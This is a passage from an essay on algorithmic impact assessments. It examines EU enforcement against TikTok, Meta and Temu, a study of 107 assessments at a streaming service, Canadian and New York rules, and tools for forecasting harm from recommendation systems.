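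The Commission enforced that duty in April 2024, after TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment (Kroet, 2024). It extended the deadline, but TikTok still didn't send what the Commission had asked for. The Commission then opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the reward programme, which it suspected could be addictive (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). TikTok suspended the programme itself that week, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

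The Commission acted quickly. The missing document gave it enough reason to act, so it never had to prove that anyone had become addicted. The case is weaker evidence that assessors can foresee harm, because nobody had to judge the quality of a forecast, and it is easy to suspect that paying people to watch videos will make them watch too many. Facebook's 2018 ranking change, by contrast, was a new set of weights in a formula. A company could easily treat such a change as routine maintenance, and under the Act the company makes the initial decision about whether a change is critical enough to assess.

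### What the companies' own assessments left out

In 2026 the Commission published three sets of preliminary findings about how social media feeds keep people scrolling. None of them is final, and the companies reject all three.

The February findings concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company's assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

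The preliminary findings against Meta in July were similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) accuses the company of failing to consider features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations, and of disregarding available information about minors' use at night. In April the Commission had called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 incomplete and arbitrary (Digital Watch's *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access*). Meta disagreed with the July findings and said they didn't properly take into account its steps to protect teenagers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026)).

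If the Commission is right about night-time use, these failures did not come from a lack of imagination. A platform already has the data to count how many 14-year-olds have its app open at two in the morning, and it needs no theory of addiction to do so.

The findings of 6 November are more interesting for forecasting, because here TikTok had named the risk. They concern "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches or likes a few videos about sadness or dieting gets more and more of them. Officials said TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but had not properly analysed them (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Investigators examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, since the alleged harm comes from repetition rather than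 any single video.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 assessment. TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm people's well-being even when every video complies with its rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also included long hours of use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the whole category Medium-High before countermeasures and Medium after them.

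The main countermeasure is software that spaces out similar videos. TikTok didn't state how much repetition the software allows. It supported the Medium rating with figures on removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures don't measure the software's effect, because the software handles videos that break no rules. Comparing what test accounts saw with the software on and off would have been a more relevant test.

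TikTok replied that the Commission had made "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate", according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). A Wall Street Journal investigation had described the risk in the summer of 2021, and a few months later TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid runs of similar videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, as Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) recounts. Five years passed between that public warning and the Commission's provisional view that TikTok hadn't assessed the problem properly.

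TikTok did run an experiment on its remedy. According to an internal review described by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, the company withheld the protection from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the videos caused the death or that the protection would have prevented it. A company needs a control group to learn whether a protection works, but in a good assessment, TikTok would have decided beforehand whether to include minors and for how long.

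The Commission has reached a final decision on one other company's assessment, fining the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for underestimating how many illegal products its customers would come across. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. In a test-purchase exercise, a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety checks. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned the company's first assessment, from 2024, and not its present systems (Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* (2026)). This is about as close as any regulator has come to checking an impact assessment against real-world evidence, which is much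 easier to do for the safety of chargers than for polarisation.

The cases against TikTok and Meta may fail in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) points out that Articles 34 and 35 never mention autoplay or infinite scroll, and that the Commission has issued no guidelines on addictive design. The companies can therefore argue that they couldn't have known what an adequate assessment had to cover. A decision could also take a long time. The Commission fined X about 17 months after its preliminary findings, and at that pace it would rule on TikTok and Meta between July 2027 and April 2028, before any appeals.

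### What 107 assessments at a streaming company found

In the European cases, a regulator described what it thought was missing from a few documents. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) covers 107 assessments from one company, a music and podcast service that operates in more than 180 countries, and includes interviews with eight employees. Teams that built recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems completed the assessments. They had to describe realistic worst cases for individuals and for society, and any downstream effects they expected.

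The table sorts their answers by a published scheme with five kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Did teams report it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation: unfair shares of money or opportunity | Yes | Ranking favours popular artists, so newer ones struggle to earn a living |
| Representation: stereotyping or neglect of a group | Yes | Listeners don't see content in their own language |
| Quality of service: the system works worse for some people | Yes | Recommendations are less relevant in a new market with little data |
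| Interpersonal: damage to relationships between people | Not among the findings | – |
| Social system: damage to society at large | Not among the findings | – |

The two kinds of harm missing from the findings are the ones that critics most often attribute to social media feeds. The teams' training probably contributed to this, because the company had taught them a framework that contained only allocation and representation, and most of what they found fell into those two categories. The product also matters, since a playlist is less likely than a political argument to turn people against each other. The teams did pay some attention to harmful content. Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with informing work on dangerous and deceptive material and with helping teams avoid unintended amplification.

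Some of the obstacles were practical. Each team assessed its own system, but what a listener sees depends on many systems working together, and teams didn't always have complete information about them. Teams struggled to measure long-term effects and had no agreed thresholds for action. They also lacked the time and engineers to run the tests they had identified as necessary. The study did not check whether the harms the teams predicted occurred.

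### Canada's form and New York's audits

Canadian officials have less freedom over what to consider, because the federal questionnaire is the same for everyone. Suppose a system for screening benefit claims scores 58% of the maximum impact, which puts it at the third of four levels. If the officials can claim at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% of that score, lowering it to about 49%. This moves the system to level two, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The designers presumably meant to reward good safeguards, but the deduction also gives departments a reason to rate their own safeguards generously.

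Few of these assessments are public. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 uses of automated tools in the federal government. The official website then held fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the 300 didn't need one, because the rule covers only newer systems that help officials make decisions about people. A map used to decide where police patrol might also fall outside the rule, because those decisions are about places.

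New York City's law on hiring software, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a measurement instead of a questionnaire. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by race and sex every year, and must publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

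The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. Perhaps hiring software is mostly fair on this measure, or perhaps employers with bad results concluded that the law didn't apply to them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. New York requires much the same statistical test that banks use on loans, but has no equivalent of bank examiners to enforce it.

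### Forecasting systems that adapt to people

Even an honest, well-staffed assessor may face a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, argue that predictive policing and social media feeds differ from systems that make one-off judgements because they change in response to people who are also responding to them. In 2014, for example, Reddit users clicked on and voted for stolen private photographs of an actor. The ranking algorithm then showed the pictures to more people, who also voted for them. An assessor could have read all of Reddit's code beforehand and found only a rule that moves popular posts up.

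Remedies can go wrong in the same way. In 2012, after pressure from advocacy groups, Instagram restricted searches for material promoting self-harm and eating disorders. The people posting this material adapted, and the material became more popular. Matias and Wright conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict or assess such systems, and that the science needed to recommend effective changes is also missing.

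They go too far in claiming that adaptive algorithms cannot be tested for bias. Ensign and colleagues' policing model and Milli and colleagues' Twitter study show that they can be. The argument is much stronger when applied to how people react to the algorithms. No amount of work on Facebook's formula in 2017 would have revealed how Polish political parties would react to it.

One reply is that an assessment can commit a company to measuring effects it can't predict. An assessor who didn't know how publishers would respond to a new ranking could have written that the company would launch the ranking in one country, have people rate a sample of news posts every month, and withdraw the ranking if the share of angry posts rose by more than a fifth. European regulators are moving in this direction. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to repeat their assessments every year, and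 the Commission wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, as Bot Mutiny notes.

An impact assessment can help by requiring a trial, but the trial itself catches the harm. The company also needs to commit to a limit that it can't quietly change. Rotterdam monitored its welfare model for four years and kept selecting people for investigation throughout.

### Tools for anticipating harm

Researchers have built structured aids to help people anticipate what could go wrong. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) ask product teams to compare how well a model must perform to be useful and safe with how well it can realistically perform, given the data and the difficulty of the task. Court transcription, for example, requires a more accurate model than voicemail transcription, because voicemail transcripts are still useful with some errors and court transcripts are not. A large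 gap between required and realistic performance is a reason not to build the system.

The risk factors come from 774 cases, of which 261 involved harm. The other 513 were widely used products and industry case studies, so the collection at least partly avoids studying only failures. However, companies' accounts of their own projects don't prove that nobody was hurt. The result is seven charts on which a team can place its idea.

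This approach would probably have worked well on the software that Plainfield's police bought, which needed to be accurate but wasn't. It suits social media feeds less well, because engagement-based ranking is good at predicting clicks and critics object to its effects when it works as intended. Saxena and colleagues define performance broadly, as meeting a human need, so a team could still have flagged the feed, but only if it already doubted that a click shows what someone needs. They also exclude deliberate misuse, such as people posting hatred in Myanmar.

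The researchers tried the charts on six case studies, in what they call a preliminary assessment. It doesn't show whether product teams would forecast better with the charts than without them. There is slightly more evidence for Farsight, a tool that shows developers related news stories and possible harms while they write instructions for a language model. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested it on 42 people, who were better at identifying potential harms on their own after using it. But a longer list of possible harms isn't necessarily a more accurate one, as Coates's path from television to divorce shows. To find out whether such tools improve forecasts, someone would have to collect predictions from teams with and without them, wait several years and score both sets.

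### An assessment of a feed in 2010

If Facebook's staff had written an impact assessment of News Feed in 2010, when the site had about 500 million users, and had chosen the categories themselves, they would probably have begun with privacy, the loudest complaint since 2006. Judging by the streaming company's teams, they would then have noted that popular pages crowd out small ones and that the feed works less well in some languages. They would probably have included bullying, because newspapers were already writing about it. They would probably have left out political polarisation. The streaming teams reported no society-wide harms, even though they worked more than a decade later, had training and were asked about effects on society. This evidence comes from one company with a different product, so the guess could be wrong.

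A list of risks like the one in the Digital Services Act would have changed the result, since staff would have had to write something about public debate. They could have cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who filter their own news may drift into like-minded groups and become more extreme. But the controversy over feeds inspired that list, so applying it to Facebook in 2010 relies partly on hindsight. Naming a risk also doesn't ensure that it is assessed well. TikTok had far more evidence in 2025 than Facebook had in 2010, yet it covered repeated exposure under a shared Medium rating and supported that rating with figures about something else. Facebook's staff might well have rated polarisation as a modest risk and mentioned that users could hide posts they disliked.

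They would almost certainly not have mentioned violence in Myanmar, where less than 1% of people were online. The closest point in the document would have been the remark about languages, which in 2010 would have looked like a customer-service problem.
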